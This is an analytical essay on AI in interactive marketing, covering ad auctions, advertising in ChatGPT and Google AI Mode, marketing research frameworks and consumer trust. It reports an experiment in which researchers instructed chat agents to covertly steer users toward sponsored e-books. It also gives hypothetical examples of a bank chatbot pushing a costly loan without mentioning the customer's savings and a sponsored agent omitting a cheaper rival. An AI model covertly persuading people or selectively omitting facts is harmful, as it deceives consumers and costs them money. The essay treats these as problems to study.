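# AI in interactive marketing: consumer trust, manipulation and engagement

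## What interactive marketing is and what AI does in it

Interactive marketing is a two-way exchange in which a firm adapts what it says or offers to each customer's responses. Good shop assistants have always done this, and mail-order firms did it more slowly, choosing which catalogue to send a household based on what it had bought from the last one. On the web, the exchange takes a fraction of a second and leaves a record. AI systems now run much of it by choosing which advertisement a person sees, ranking the products on the page, writing the sales copy and chatting with customers.

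Broadcast advertising runs one way. A phone maker that buys thirty seconds of television shows the same film to everyone watching, including people who bought a phone last week, and finds out late and roughly, from sales figures or surveys, whether it worked. An interactive marketer sees each customer's searches, clicks, questions and abandoned baskets as they happen, and uses them to decide what to send that customer next. A banner that looks the same to every visitor is still broadcast advertising, even though it is online.

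### One purchase, from first search to repair

When a shopper types "phone with good battery" into a search engine, an auction decides which advertisements will appear before the page loads. The auction uses her query, her rough location and any record the search company holds of her earlier searches and visits. Almost none of this needs a person at the moment of sale. Contrary Research's *Artificial Influence* describes how advertisers use one kind of software to bid automatically across many sites, while publishers use another to auction their space.

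The highest bidder does not always win an advertising auction. OpenAI calls its auction for advertisements in ChatGPT "a relevance-weighted, second-price auction", a phrase that appears in *What Is LLM Ad Infrastructure?* (2026), a guide from the advertising-software vendor Lapis. The platform multiplies each bid by a score for how well the advertisement fits. If one phone maker bids $3 and scores 0.2, while another bids $2 and scores 0.5, the products are 0.6 and 1.0, so the lower bidder wins. In the usual second-price form, it then pays only what it needed to beat its rival, here 0.6 divided by 0.5, or $1.20. Advertisers pay, and the platform tries to increase its revenue from the slot. The shopper's interest affects the result through the relevance score, which in most such systems is largely a prediction of what she will click.

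When a shopper clicks through to an online shop with four hundred phones, a ranking system decides which twenty she sees first. It bases the ranking on what she has viewed and bought, what similar customers bought, and the details of each product. Shops commonly train these systems to increase clicks or purchases, sometimes weighted by profit margin. The shop pays for the system out of its sales, and manufacturers may pay the shop for a higher position. The exact training target matters because a system trained on purchases will promote a phone that many people buy and then return, unless the shop subtracts returns.

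She leaves without buying, and that evening an advertisement for one of the phones appears beside something else she is reading. An AI system may well have written it. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) reports in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* that an advertiser on ChatGPT can enter a web address or a goal and get back suggested text and pictures, and that OpenAI is adding tools that adjust the wording to the conversation and translate it into the user's language. The system uses the advertiser's material and the context in which the advertisement will run. The advertiser pays, and judges the result by clicks, purchases, or the cost of winning each new customer.

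Still undecided, she asks a conversational agent, an AI system that talks with customers in ordinary language. It might be a general assistant such as ChatGPT or a shop's own chatbot. Its input is everything she types and the instructions of whoever runs it. Developers train general assistants largely on people's judgements of which answers are better, and a firm that builds a shop chatbot on top of one adds its own aims in plain words, such as selling more accessories, so no single number describes what the agent is meant to increase. Its revenue can come from her subscription, from advertisers, or from the shop.

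She could also have a shopping agent search, compare or buy for her. Its input is her request, her budget and permission to use her card, and its instruction is to complete the purchase as she described it. The agent's maker has some reason to please her if she pays a subscription, but a maker that takes a commission from shops earns nothing when she decides to keep her old phone. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites industry forecasts, made by people with something to sell, that put such purchases at up to $1 trillion of American retail revenue by 2030 and $3 to $5 trillion worldwide.

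Three months later the screen cracks, and she opens a chat with the shop. The agent reads her order record and the warranty terms. The shop pays for the agent, usually wants it to settle the matter without a human employee, and may also have it offer her insurance or a newer model. Her complaint then becomes part of the record that shapes the next advertisement she sees.

Someone other than the shopper pays for the AI system almost everywhere in this chain. The payer's interests can still overlap with hers. A shop that sells her a phone she likes is more likely to sell her the next one, and a well-chosen advertisement can save her an hour. But the systems are used to raise clicks, sales and revenue, and her interests count only to the extent that serving them also raises those measures.

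### How a chat assistant comes to recommend a product

When the shopper asks an agent for a phone with a good battery, the agent already has an instruction from the operator, the firm running the service. The operator places this text ahead of the conversation, and the shopper normally never sees it. The model then turns her words into a search of a product catalogue or the web and gets back a list of candidates. AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, does this on a large scale. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes how one of Google's Gemini models splits a question into many related searches. Finally, the agent's model writes one answer from the results, choosing which products to name, in what order, and what to say about each.

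Sponsors can pay to influence any of these points. Salvi and colleagues compared ways of promoting sponsored products by building agents for choosing an electronic book from a real catalogue. They secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. In one version, the agent listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. In another, the researchers left the display unchanged and told the model to nudge people towards the sponsored titles. In a further version, they also told it to hide the nudging. Telling the model to persuade people changed their choices far more than the order of the list did.

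Ordinary online advertisements occupy their own space on the page. People can scroll past them, block them with software, or learn to recognize them, although many still fail to. Salvi and colleagues argue that this separation disappears in a conversation, because the same model answers the question, selects and frames the products, and adapts its language as it goes. They list techniques the model could use, including social proof (mentioning how many others bought the item), anchoring (showing an expensive option first so that the next looks cheap) and selective emphasis.

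Selective emphasis seems the hardest of these to police. Suppose the agent tells our shopper that a certain phone has the best battery at its price. The claim may be true, but the agent may have included it because the maker paid, and left out an equally good phone with a better camera. An ad label like those on banners can't be put on a phone that the answer leaves out. Salvi and colleagues add that outsiders cannot easily audit such a system without seeing its objectives and logs.

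The advertising that OpenAI and Google have announced is milder than the persuading agents in that experiment. Both companies describe labelled placements below or beside the answer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that OpenAI's advertising system also shares neither models nor code with the system that writes ChatGPT's answers. One part of the advertising system converts the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and looks for advertisements close to them. A language model reads the chat and suggests candidates, and an auction sets the placement and the price. Further checks cover relevance, likely engagement, policy and the advertiser's budget, and can drop an advertisement that looks inappropriate or arrives too late. The chosen advertisement appears under the reply, with a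 neutral introduction written by a different model.

This prevents sponsors from directly changing the wording of an answer. Advertising could still influence answers more slowly through training, since the same company earns the advertising money and decides what counts as a good answer. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users can know that accuracy comes before profit if a firm trains or tunes a model to bring in advertising revenue. The published design shows no sign that OpenAI does this, and the company has promised not to, but users cannot check from inside a chat.

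### Which assistants carry advertising in late 2026

AI assistants were already carrying advertisements by 2024. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024) reports that Microsoft had long placed search advertisements in its Copilot assistant, and that in October 2024 Google announced advertisements in AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results. Microsoft was by then planning a feature that would draw on the whole conversation, not only the latest question. Privacy International was concerned because people tell chatbots things, about their health for example, that they might never type into a search box. It also rightly advised skepticism about OpenAI's statement at the time that it was not interested in advertising.

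On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, two days after Google had said it had no current plans for any in its Gemini app, as Goldman (2026), in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, noted. The rules are in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026):

- Advertisements do not influence answers, and appear separately with a clear label.
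- Advertisers do not see conversations, and OpenAI does not sell them user data.
- Users can turn off personalisation and clear the data used for advertising.
- OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts user trust ahead of revenue.
- Only the free tier and Go, the $8-a-month tier, carry advertisements. More expensive plans do not.

For the test, the company also excluded users it knew or predicted to be under 18 and kept advertisements away from health, mental health and politics.

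The promise of privacy is limited. Advertisers learn only totals, such as views and clicks, but OpenAI itself uses the conversation to choose the advertisement. When the test began on 9 February, the company explained in a notice, published in Thai as *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (2026), that it matched advertisements to the topic of the chat, past chats and the user's earlier interactions with advertisements. Free users could opt out of advertisements but would then get fewer messages a day. In March OpenAI reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and low rates of dismissal. It gave no figures for either, and a few weeks is a short time for trust to decline.

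ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly since then. By 31 August, it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, which helps pay for the free tier, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). It had 20,000 advertisers in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* gives totals of 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers and 1.2 billion weekly users by 21 October.

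In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced a test of a new format, Sponsored Agents, in which a user who clicks an advertisement can talk to an agent sponsored by the business. 최 reports that OpenAI labels this conversation as advertising and keeps it separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats. This is a clear case of interactive marketing done by AI, because the seller's agent answers the shopper's questions about, for example, battery life.

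Advertisers pay for such formats because they can measure the results. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a news summary of the company's October announcement, includes some early results from measurement firms. WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each customer attributed to ChatGPT than its average for paid search, and 67% of the extra purchases that the ads brought Dose, a wellness brand, came from new customers. These are hand-picked successes, so they are weak evidence about the typical campaign. They do show what advertisers measure, but they don't include whether the new customers were glad they made the purchase.

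Google has moved in the same direction through search. In late October it extended advertisements in AI Mode to ten more countries, including India, Canada and Nigeria, and promised to label them clearly (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom were to follow before the end of the year (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*). In the United States, sponsored results now also appear under follow-up questions. *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) describes a conversation on 6 November in which rows of sponsored phones and phone cases followed two of the turns. American advertisers cannot opt out of these placements, and Google does not tell them which turn of a conversation an advertisement appeared in. The Gemini app may be next. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata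 sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) reported on 5 December that a job advertisement from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, points to plans for advertising based on users' conversations.

It is unclear exactly how many people shop this way. The surveys that Salvi and colleagues cite found that 30 to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. The purchase figure probably covers a range of behaviour, from asking for gift ideas to letting software fill the basket. Both figures predate advertising in ChatGPT and are likely to be higher now.

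A large share of shoppers already take advice from systems that advertisers help pay for, and researchers ask four questions about this. Can consumers trust these systems, meaning depend on conduct they cannot fully check, and do the systems deserve that trust? When does influence over a purchase, which all marketing seeks, become manipulation? What do platforms measure when they measure engagement, the clicks, minutes and messages that many of these systems aim to increase? Are consumers better off with the help than without it, for example by getting a phone that suits them at a fair price?

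## The frameworks researchers use and the questions they ask

Marketing scholars had been studying AI for more than a decade before ChatGPT began showing ads, and they have organized their findings into frameworks. A framework is mostly a list of things worth measuring, with some idea of which ones affect which. Researchers build surveys and experiments around these lists, so anything missing from them tends to go unmeasured. The main frameworks describe well what AI does for a firm and how customers react to it, but they are much weaker on whether customers end up better off.

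### Antecedents, contexts and outcomes

*Artificial intelligence in interactive marketing* (Peltier, Dahl and Schibrowsky, 2023) presents the broadest of these frameworks, based on a review of 16 marketing journals and more than 300 works. It sorts the research into three parts. Antecedents are the conditions that affect whether and how people use an AI system. Usage contexts are the situations in which buyers and sellers interact through it. Value co-creation outcomes are what the two sides get from the exchange.

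Value co-creation is the idea that a firm and its customers produce a product's value together, through use and interaction. *Exploration on the Core Elements of Value Co-creation Driven by AI* traces the idea to the management scholar C. K. Prahalad, and its best-known form is the "service-dominant logic" that Stephen Vargo and Robert Lusch set out in 2004. They hold that a car has value for its owner only when she drives it, so her driving skill and the errands she runs help produce that value. In the older view, the factory puts value into the car and the buyer uses it up.

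Theorists in this tradition separate operand resources, which people act on, from operant resources, such as skill and knowledge, which act on other resources. AI can be either, according to *From “Human-to-Human” to “Human-to-Non-human”*. A banking app is an operand resource when a customer uses it to move money, and an operant one when it predicts what she wants to do and prompts her to do it.

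A chatbot in a bank's app is a good example because Dahl and Peltier had already worked on banks. *Digital servitization value co-creation framework for AI services* (Manser Payne, Dahl and Peltier, 2021) uses much the same three parts to describe banks, their customers and financial-technology firms.

The antecedents are the factors already present before a customer's first chat. Manser Payne, Peltier and Barger (2021), in *Enhancing the value co-creation process*, surveyed 218 people about AI in mobile banking and modelled five influences on how valuable they thought it would be: their opinion of the bank's current service, the benefits they saw in how the bank delivers it, their general worries about data security, how safe particular mobile services seemed, and their view of AI service itself. Respondents saw the value mainly in getting transactions done and less in any relationship with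 the bank. They had all grown up with digital technology, and the survey measured their opinions of AI banking, which may differ from its effect on their finances.

The usage context is what a customer uses the chatbot for. Checking a balance takes seconds, while asking whether she can afford a certain mortgage means telling the bank about her income and plans. The framework for banks distinguishes lower from higher levels of engagement in this way, and its research agenda includes how each affects the firm's performance.

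There are outcomes for both the customer and the bank. She may get a clear answer at eleven at night. The bank avoids a phone call and gains a record that she is thinking of buying a house.

This framework helps explain why the same software succeeds at one bank and fails at another, since customers arrive with different experiences and ask for different things. It also covers the instructions a bank gives its chatbot, because Peltier and colleagues include AI design factors. Its weakness is that the name of the third part implies that the exchange produces value for both sides, so a researcher who follows the framework will look for how much value there is and may never check whether one side lost.

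### Journeys, capabilities and plans

Other scholars use the customer journey, a model from Lemon and Verhoef that follows the customer from first noticing a need to what happens after the purchase. A touch point is any moment on this path when the customer meets the firm. *AI-powered touch points in the customer journey* (He and Zhang, 2022) arranges 239 articles along the path and lists what makes customers accept AI at each stage and what makes it effective. *Artificial intelligence-enabled personalization in interactive marketing* (Gao and Liu, 2022) divides personalisation into profiling, navigation, nudges and retention, spread over five stages. At our bank, profiling might mean noticing that a customer's rent has gone up, navigation might mean showing her three mortgages out of sixty, and a nudge might be a reminder that the rate expires on Friday. Retention might mean that the app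 offers her a better rate when she starts moving her savings elsewhere.

The journey makes it easy to see how information from one stage gets used in the next, as when the phone buyer's complaint shaped the next advertisement she saw. Gao and Liu also discuss the dilemmas that personalisation raises at each stage. But the goal of the journey is a purchase and, ideally, a repeat purchase. If the chatbot explains the costs so well that the customer decides to keep renting, she counts as a customer who dropped out, even though the advice may have been very good for her.

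Davenport, Guha and colleagues (2019), in *How artificial intelligence will change the future of marketing*, classify AI applications by their level of intelligence, by whether they analyse numbers or harder material such as text, voice and faces, and by whether they sit inside a robot. Intelligence ranges from task automation, where a system follows rules in a predictable setting, to context awareness, where it handles situations it wasn't programmed for. A Bank of Montreal call-centre system is near the simple end on all three. When a customer who has looked at mortgages online rings, the software reorders the mortgage offers on the employee's screen. Conversica's sales assistant, Angie, has a harder task. It emails up to 30,000 possible customers a month, interprets their replies and passes promising customers to human salespeople.

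The classification helps explain consumers' resistance to AI. Davenport and colleagues cite studies showing that people are less willing to use AI for tasks that seem to need feeling or intuition, and that a robot that looks almost human can unsettle them. The classification is dated in one respect. In 2019, Davenport and colleagues thought context awareness was distant, and they cited a survey of AI researchers that put the chance of it by 2050 at 50%. General assistants now work with text, pictures and figures together and take on unfamiliar tasks, and the same model can write a bank's advertisements and answer its customers. The level of intelligence therefore distinguishes applications less well than it did. Applications now differ more in the instructions they follow and who wrote them, which none of the three dimensions covers.

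Huang and Rust, whose earlier work on types of machine intelligence Davenport and colleagues use, wrote their framework to help managers plan. It is a cycle of marketing research, strategy and action, in which the results of action become data for the next round of research. They assign three kinds of AI to each stage: mechanical AI for routine work, thinking AI for finding patterns and making decisions, and feeling AI for handling emotions and conversation. They add that no AI truly feels yet, so "feeling AI" means ordinary analysis applied to emotional data. At the bank, mechanical AI collects the transactions, thinking AI picks out customers who may need a loan, and the chatbot, as feeling AI, handles the conversation.

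Of these frameworks, Huang and Rust's best shows a chat as one step in a seller's plan, and it also gives the customer the smallest role. Although it pairs the seller's side of each marketing action with the customer's side, the customer appears mostly as a source of data and a target.

In *Consumers and Artificial Intelligence*, Puntoni, Reczek and colleagues start from what the consumer experiences. They describe four experiences, each with a possible benefit and a possible harm. People who give up data can be served or exploited, and those classified by a system may feel understood or misunderstood. Handing over a task can empower or replace them, and talking with a machine can make them feel connected or alienated. In one case, a sex worker who had hidden her identity on Facebook was shocked when the site recommended some of her regular clients as people she might know.

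Of these frameworks, Puntoni and colleagues' comes closest to addressing whether AI marketing works against consumers, but the harms it covers are still largely ones that consumers feel. They advise managers to study feelings of exploitation partly because such feelings "prevent consumers from seeing the value firms can provide". A customer who never notices that she overpaid doesn't feel exploited, and a firm that followed the advice could reduce these feelings without changing its prices.

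### Harms in the marketing journals

In *Not all sunshine and rainbows* (2024), Labrecque, Peña and colleagues asked how much the field had written about harm. They reviewed 290 articles from 15 high-ranking marketing journals over ten years and found that 33, about one in nine, addressed a possible "dark side" of AI marketing. Labrecque reports these figures in *What's the down side of using algorithms to sell products and brands* (2025), a Sun Journal article for general readers.

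One framework groups the concerns into three areas: individual consumers, society and the law. The newspaper article doesn't sort its examples, but most are easy to place. AI beauty filters that set unreal standards and may trigger depression harm individuals, especially young women. Sexualised images of women and convincing fake videos harm many people besides those who see them, so they belong with society. Using artists' work without regard for their rights is at least partly a legal matter.

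Because the journals offered so little, the team also compared the leading ethical principles of three large developers, Google, IBM and Meta, with media reports of AI incidents. This set what the companies say they are trying to prevent against what has gone wrong anyway. For example, if a developer promises fairness and reporters then find an image tool that keeps producing sexualised images of women, researchers can ask what effect those images have in advertisements. The team proposes questions of this kind for future work.

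Starting from company principles and news reports is sensible for a subject with few studies, but both sources lean towards certain harms. Companies write their own principles, and few are likely to promise not to sell people things they don't need. Reporters pick up striking failures, so a fake video of a celebrity is probably more likely to make the news than ten thousand people each paying a little too much for a loan. The one-in-nine figure is also hard to interpret by itself, because nobody knows what the right share would be, and lawyers and computer scientists publish on these harms in other journals.

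The way researchers measure harm seems to me a bigger problem than the count. *The dark side of artificial intelligence in marketing* pools 45 studies with 19,503 participants. It covers privacy concern, perceived risk, alienation and "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is particular about you. All four have a negative effect on customers' trust, attitudes and behaviour. Even here, the harms are ones customers perceive, and the evidence that they matter is that customers respond less favourably to the AI. This approach would miss a harm that customers never notice.

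### Agents and consumer emancipation

By 2026 researchers also had to account for software that makes purchases for consumers. *The AI Agent in the Room*, an editorial that maps articles published in leading marketing journals between 2020 and 2026, defines AI agents by their autonomy, their ability to learn and remember, and their connection to outside tools. It separates advisory agents, which recommend, from transactional agents, which carry out the decision. A purchase through either type has three stages: the consumer writes a prompt, the agent processes it, and the consumer responds to the result.

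Two feedback loops run across repeated purchases. The consumer's experience shapes how much she trusts the agent and delegates to it, and the agent updates its model of her. A customer whose agent found her a decent savings account in March may check less carefully when it picks a loan in June, and by then the agent has three more months of data on her habits.

Most of the research the editorial covers concerns the last stage, how consumers respond to recommendations. There is little on how people write prompts, how agents process them, privacy, transparency or the relationship that develops over time. Research on reactions is extensive enough that Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Customer Reactions to AI Agent Implementation*, could pool 266 effects from 48 articles with 50,976 participants. They wanted to find out when customers react well to AI agents and when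 they react badly.

Convenience probably explains much of this. A researcher can show half of a group a recommendation labelled as coming from AI and the other half the same recommendation attributed to a person, and get results in a week. Studying how an agent arrived at the recommendation requires logs and instructions that only the operator has. As a result, researchers know most about how consumers respond to recommendations, which firms can already observe.

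The editorial also raises the possibility that people increasingly form their preferences in conversation with the agent, whereas earlier theory assumed they arrived with their own. This would weaken much of the evidence based on customers' choices. If a customer wanted a fixed-rate loan only after twenty minutes with a chatbot that favoured fixed rates, her choice of one shows little about what suits her.

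Other agendas from the period fill part of the gap. Cambridge Service Alliance's *Are Service Providers Ready for a Future with Personal AI-Agents?* sorts personal agents by the goals and control of consumers and service providers, with vulnerable customers of financial firms as a main concern. I find this the most useful addition because controlling an agent doesn't guarantee that it serves your goals. A customer may be able to switch off every feature of an agent that still pursues the bank's goals. SERVSIG's *Call for papers for a Special Issue of Psychology & Marketing* includes the question of how repeated delegation affects people's confidence in their own decisions. *AI transforming B2C relationships and relational exchange theory* (2026) points out that the standard theory of business relationships assumed human intentions and moral agency on both sides, which matters for whether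 trust in an AI seller makes sense.

The sharpest criticism comes from macromarketing, the study of how marketing affects society as a whole. In 2026 the *Journal of Macromarketing* published several articles on consumer emancipation, roughly consumers' freedom to act for themselves in markets that firms do not control. *Artificial Intelligence and Consumer Emancipation* (2026) states the criticism most plainly, arguing that most research on AI in marketing takes the firm's point of view and focuses mainly on performance.

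*The Emancipation Paradox* (2026) sets out when AI helps consumers and when it oppresses them. AI strengthens people's ability to choose when they can see how the algorithm works, the relationship is authentic and personalisation requires little loss of privacy. When these conditions fail, firms can use AI for surveillance and for dark patterns, designs that push users into choices against their intentions. Commuri and Aggarwal, in *Algorithms in Marketing Systems* (2026), describe new kinds of market failure, including "preference manufacture", a stronger form of the worry about preferences raised in the editorial. Sheth, Uslay and colleagues, in *A Tri-Sector Model for Market Emancipation*, want firms, governments and civil society to share the governance of these markets.

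The charge that the field takes the firm's side is fair about what researchers measure. It is less fair about their aims, since Peltier and colleagues set out to explain how AI can benefit both parties, and Puntoni and colleagues start from the consumer. The emancipation articles are also only theoretical so far. The propositions in *The Emancipation Paradox* have not been tested, and terms like "authentic relationship" will be hard to measure. Airoldi and Rokka (2022) had already argued that consumers and algorithms keep adjusting to each other, and that the result is neither manipulation from above nor emancipation from below. That may well be right for a music service, which listeners retrain by skipping songs all day. It seems less apt for loans, which most people take out too rarely to retrain the algorithm in the same way.

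### When the firm gains and the customer loses

Suppose a customer needs $2,000 for a new boiler. She has $3,000 in a savings account at the same bank, earning 1%. The bank has instructed its chatbot to sell more loans. The chatbot offers her $2,000 over two years at 18%, approves the loan in four minutes and does not mention her savings. She will pay just under $100 a month and about $396 in interest altogether. If she had used her savings instead and replaced the money over the same two years, she would have lost about $20 in interest.

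By the usual measures the chat went very well. The customer found it quick and polite, is now more comfortable with AI banking, and would use it again. The bank made a loan without paying an employee to arrange it. In *Artificial intelligence and value co-creation*, Chandra and Rahman (2023) reviewed 108 articles and came to see the interaction between customer and AI as a continual exchange of advantages. In this case, the customer got speed and convenience but paid about $375 more than she had to. In the terms of service-dominant logic, the chatbot was the operant resource, meaning one that acts on other resources, and the customer came close to being an operand resource that the bank's software acted on.

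A defender of co-creation could reasonably reply that some people borrow while holding savings because they want cash for emergencies, and that this customer may be one of them and happy to pay $375 to keep that cash. To find out, a researcher would have to know what she would have chosen if she had seen both options, and a satisfaction survey after the chat does not measure that. She will see the repayments every month, but she may never learn what the alternative would have cost.

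The reported successes also fail to show whether customers benefited. Davenport and colleagues describe Kanetix, a Canadian site for comparing car insurance, which used AI to separate people who were nearly certain to buy, people who almost certainly would not, and people in between. It aimed its advertising and incentives at those in between. Sales to previously undecided customers rose by more than 20%, and Kanetix estimated a return of 2.3 times its investment in the AI. Those customers may also have got better policies, since a comparison site can save people money, but the sales and return figures would look the same if they had got worse ones. The scheme also withheld incentives from the people most certain to buy, which put them at a disadvantage for being predictable.

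Some service researchers answer that value can also be co-destroyed. The term now appears in the AI literature, where a call for papers from Emerald Publishing lists the "potential to co-destruct value" among the technology's negative sides. Co-destruction is usually defined as an interaction that leaves at least one party worse off. This improves the framework, which can now account for cases where only the customer loses.

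The term "co-destruction" solves only part of the problem. It best fits a breakdown, such as a chatbot repeatedly misreading a question until the customer gives up and the bank loses the sale. Nothing broke down in the boiler loan. Little value was destroyed either, because most of the $396 moved from the borrower's account to the bank's. The "co-" is also awkward, since it makes her a partner in a loss caused by an instruction she could not see. And researchers still have to measure how she did before they can label the chat creation or destruction, a step missing from the original framework.

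It would be better to measure results for the company and its customers separately, and to compare each with what would have happened otherwise. A bank, for example, could randomly assign some customers to a chatbot instructed to sell loans and others to one instructed to find the cheapest way to meet their need. A year later it could compare the two groups' interest paid, missed payments and savings, and ask customers in both whether they would make the same choice again after seeing all the options. It would report its profit from each group separately from these customer results. Most of the data is already in the bank's records, but outside researchers would need its permission to run the test, and the bank would be paying to find out whether some of its income depends on customers not knowing their options.

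## Consumer trust: what it is, what moves it and when it is warranted

The customer who took the boiler loan was more comfortable with AI banking after her chat. A survey would have recorded this as a gain in trust, although she had probably overpaid. Explaining what went wrong requires separate terms for her attitude, her actions and how much trust the bank deserved.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

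*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The person trusting expects the other party to do something that matters to her, and is willing to depend on that party whether or not she can monitor or control it. The paper is about colleagues and managers, but its definition also suits shoppers well.

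Reliance means depending on something, such as taking out a loan an assistant suggested, or paying at a shop it linked to without checking the web address. People can rely on something they don't trust. If a bank closes its branches and its phone line, its customers have to use the chatbot whether or not they trust it. A shopper may buy from a shop she distrusts because her card company will refund her if nothing arrives. Mayer and colleagues make the same point about cooperation, which can come from outside controls or a lack of alternatives rather than from trust.

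They also separate trust from predictability. Employees may be able to predict that a boss will punish whoever brings bad news, so they keep it to themselves. A chatbot that always recommends the most expensive insurance is also predictable.

Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make it sensible to depend on someone or something. Mayer and colleagues list ability, benevolence and integrity, or more plainly competence, goodwill and honesty. Competence is specific to a task, so an assistant can be excellent at comparing cameras and poor at telling a real shop from a fake one. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, and a firm that consistently pursues profit at all costs would normally lack it.

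Goodwill is the difficult part of trust to apply to marketing. Mayer and colleagues define it as wanting to do good to the other person "aside from an egocentric profit motive", but a shop's chatbot is usually helpful because the shop wants sales. A customer who expects the shop to treat her well to keep her business may be right. On this account, though, she is relying on its interests matching hers rather than trusting it, so she should be more careful where those interests differ.

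The definition covers parties that people see as acting by their own will, so it fits software awkwardly. Lee and See adapted the idea to machines, and *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) summarises their three bases for trust in automation as performance (how well the system works), process (how it works) and purpose (what it is for). Purpose takes the place of goodwill because a chatbot may have no wishes for its customer, but whoever wrote its instructions had a reason for doing so.

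In Mayer and colleagues' model, trust depends on how able, benevolent and honest the other party *seems*, and on how readily the person trusts in general. Trust can therefore rise while the other party's conduct stays the same or gets worse.

### An accurate assistant that works for a seller

Suppose a kitchen shop pays for one of the Sponsored Agents that OpenAI is testing in ChatGPT. A man asks whether a dishwasher is quiet enough for a studio flat. The agent correctly answers that it runs at 42 decibels and fits a 60-centimetre gap, but does not mention that another shop sells an equally quiet model for $150 less.

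He now depends on three parties. He needs the AI system to get the facts right, and the shop to deliver the machine, honour the warranty and instruct its agent fairly. He also needs OpenAI, which hosts the conversation, to keep the agent away from his other chats, as it has promised.

A shopper could be right to trust a shop's AI agent about how loud a dishwasher is but wrong to trust its advice on which one to buy. He might also have good reason to trust the shop's warranty, having bought there for years, while knowing nothing about how the shop instructs its agent. A survey that asks how much he trusts "the assistant" combines these judgments into one number. An inaccurate assistant with no seller behind it might recommend a dishwasher that went out of production last year, and he would discover the mistake when he tried to buy it, whereas he may never learn about a cheaper model that the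 shop's agent left out.

Consumers' beliefs about an AI can also affect their trust in the brand that uses it. Lefkeli, Karataş and Gürhan-Canli ran two pilot studies and nine experiments with 2,887 people, and found that consumers trusted a brand less after giving information to an AI than after giving it to a human. People assumed that the AI shared their information with a larger audience, and so felt more exploited.

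### What raises and lowers trust

People trust AI more when they can see that it is competent. *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), links trust in chatbots to how useful and how human-like people find them. Usefulness matters more in Western cultures and human-likeness matters more in Eastern ones.

Visible mistakes lower consumer trust, sometimes too far. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion", in which people who had watched an algorithm make errors often chose a human forecaster instead, even when the algorithm was more accurate overall. In 2019 Logg and colleagues found "algorithm appreciation", in which people gave the same advice more weight when it seemed to come from an algorithm. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) treats both findings as evidence that trust in algorithmic advice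 depends on the context. The difference may depend partly on whether people have seen the system fail, and shoppers often haven't. For example, someone who gets a decent phone has no reason to suspect that the assistant left out a better one.

Human-like cues can raise trust even when the system is no more competent. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 Americans used a simulated language model that answered either in text or in text and speech. Those who also heard a voice rated the information as more accurate. Using "I" instead of "the system" in the model's answers also raised accuracy ratings and lowered perceived risk, but in only one of the contexts tested.

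Such cues don't work everywhere. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) pooled 943 effects from 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms in marketing roles. A sense of dealing with something human clearly helped only one of the three kinds of agent and could be irrelevant or even harmful for the others. The effect of the task also differs by kind of agent, so a finding about a robot that serves coffee may not hold for a chatbot that sells insurance.

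Worries about AI pull trust down. *The dark side of artificial intelligence in marketing*, by Barari, Ferm and colleagues, gives the most direct estimates of how much. The coefficients for trust and purchase in its statistical model, which covers 50 separate samples, were:

| What customers perceive | Trust | Purchase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk in using the AI | −0.29 | −0.40 |
| Threat to privacy | −0.23 | −0.23 |
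| Loss of human contact (alienation) | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Neglect of what is particular to them (uniqueness neglect) | −0.09 | −0.10 |

The model predicts that a customer whose sense of risk is one standard deviation above average will have trust 0.29 standard deviations below average, at about the 39th percentile. The same increase in alienation, the sense of missing a human touch, would put her at about the 46th percentile, a shift that would be hard to notice in any one customer. Risk and privacy therefore matter far more to trust than alienation does, and their links with trust were stronger online than offline. Trust in turn has positive links, in the same units, with purchase (0.44), loyalty (0.44) and well-being (0.42).

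Most of the studies behind these numbers are surveys that report correlations. If the same person rates her privacy worries, her trust and her intention to buy in one sitting, a general dislike of AI will affect all three answers and make them correlate. Trust and well-being may be linked because trusting an AI service makes people happier, or equally because people trust services that have treated them well.

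### Does it still matter that the seller is a machine?

For several years the best-known answer came from *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), which randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to tightly scripted loan-renewal calls from either a chatbot or a human employee. When the chatbot did not disclose what it was, it sold as well as proficient employees and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, and judged the same chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Purchases fell less when the disclosure came later in the call or when the customer had earlier experience with AI.

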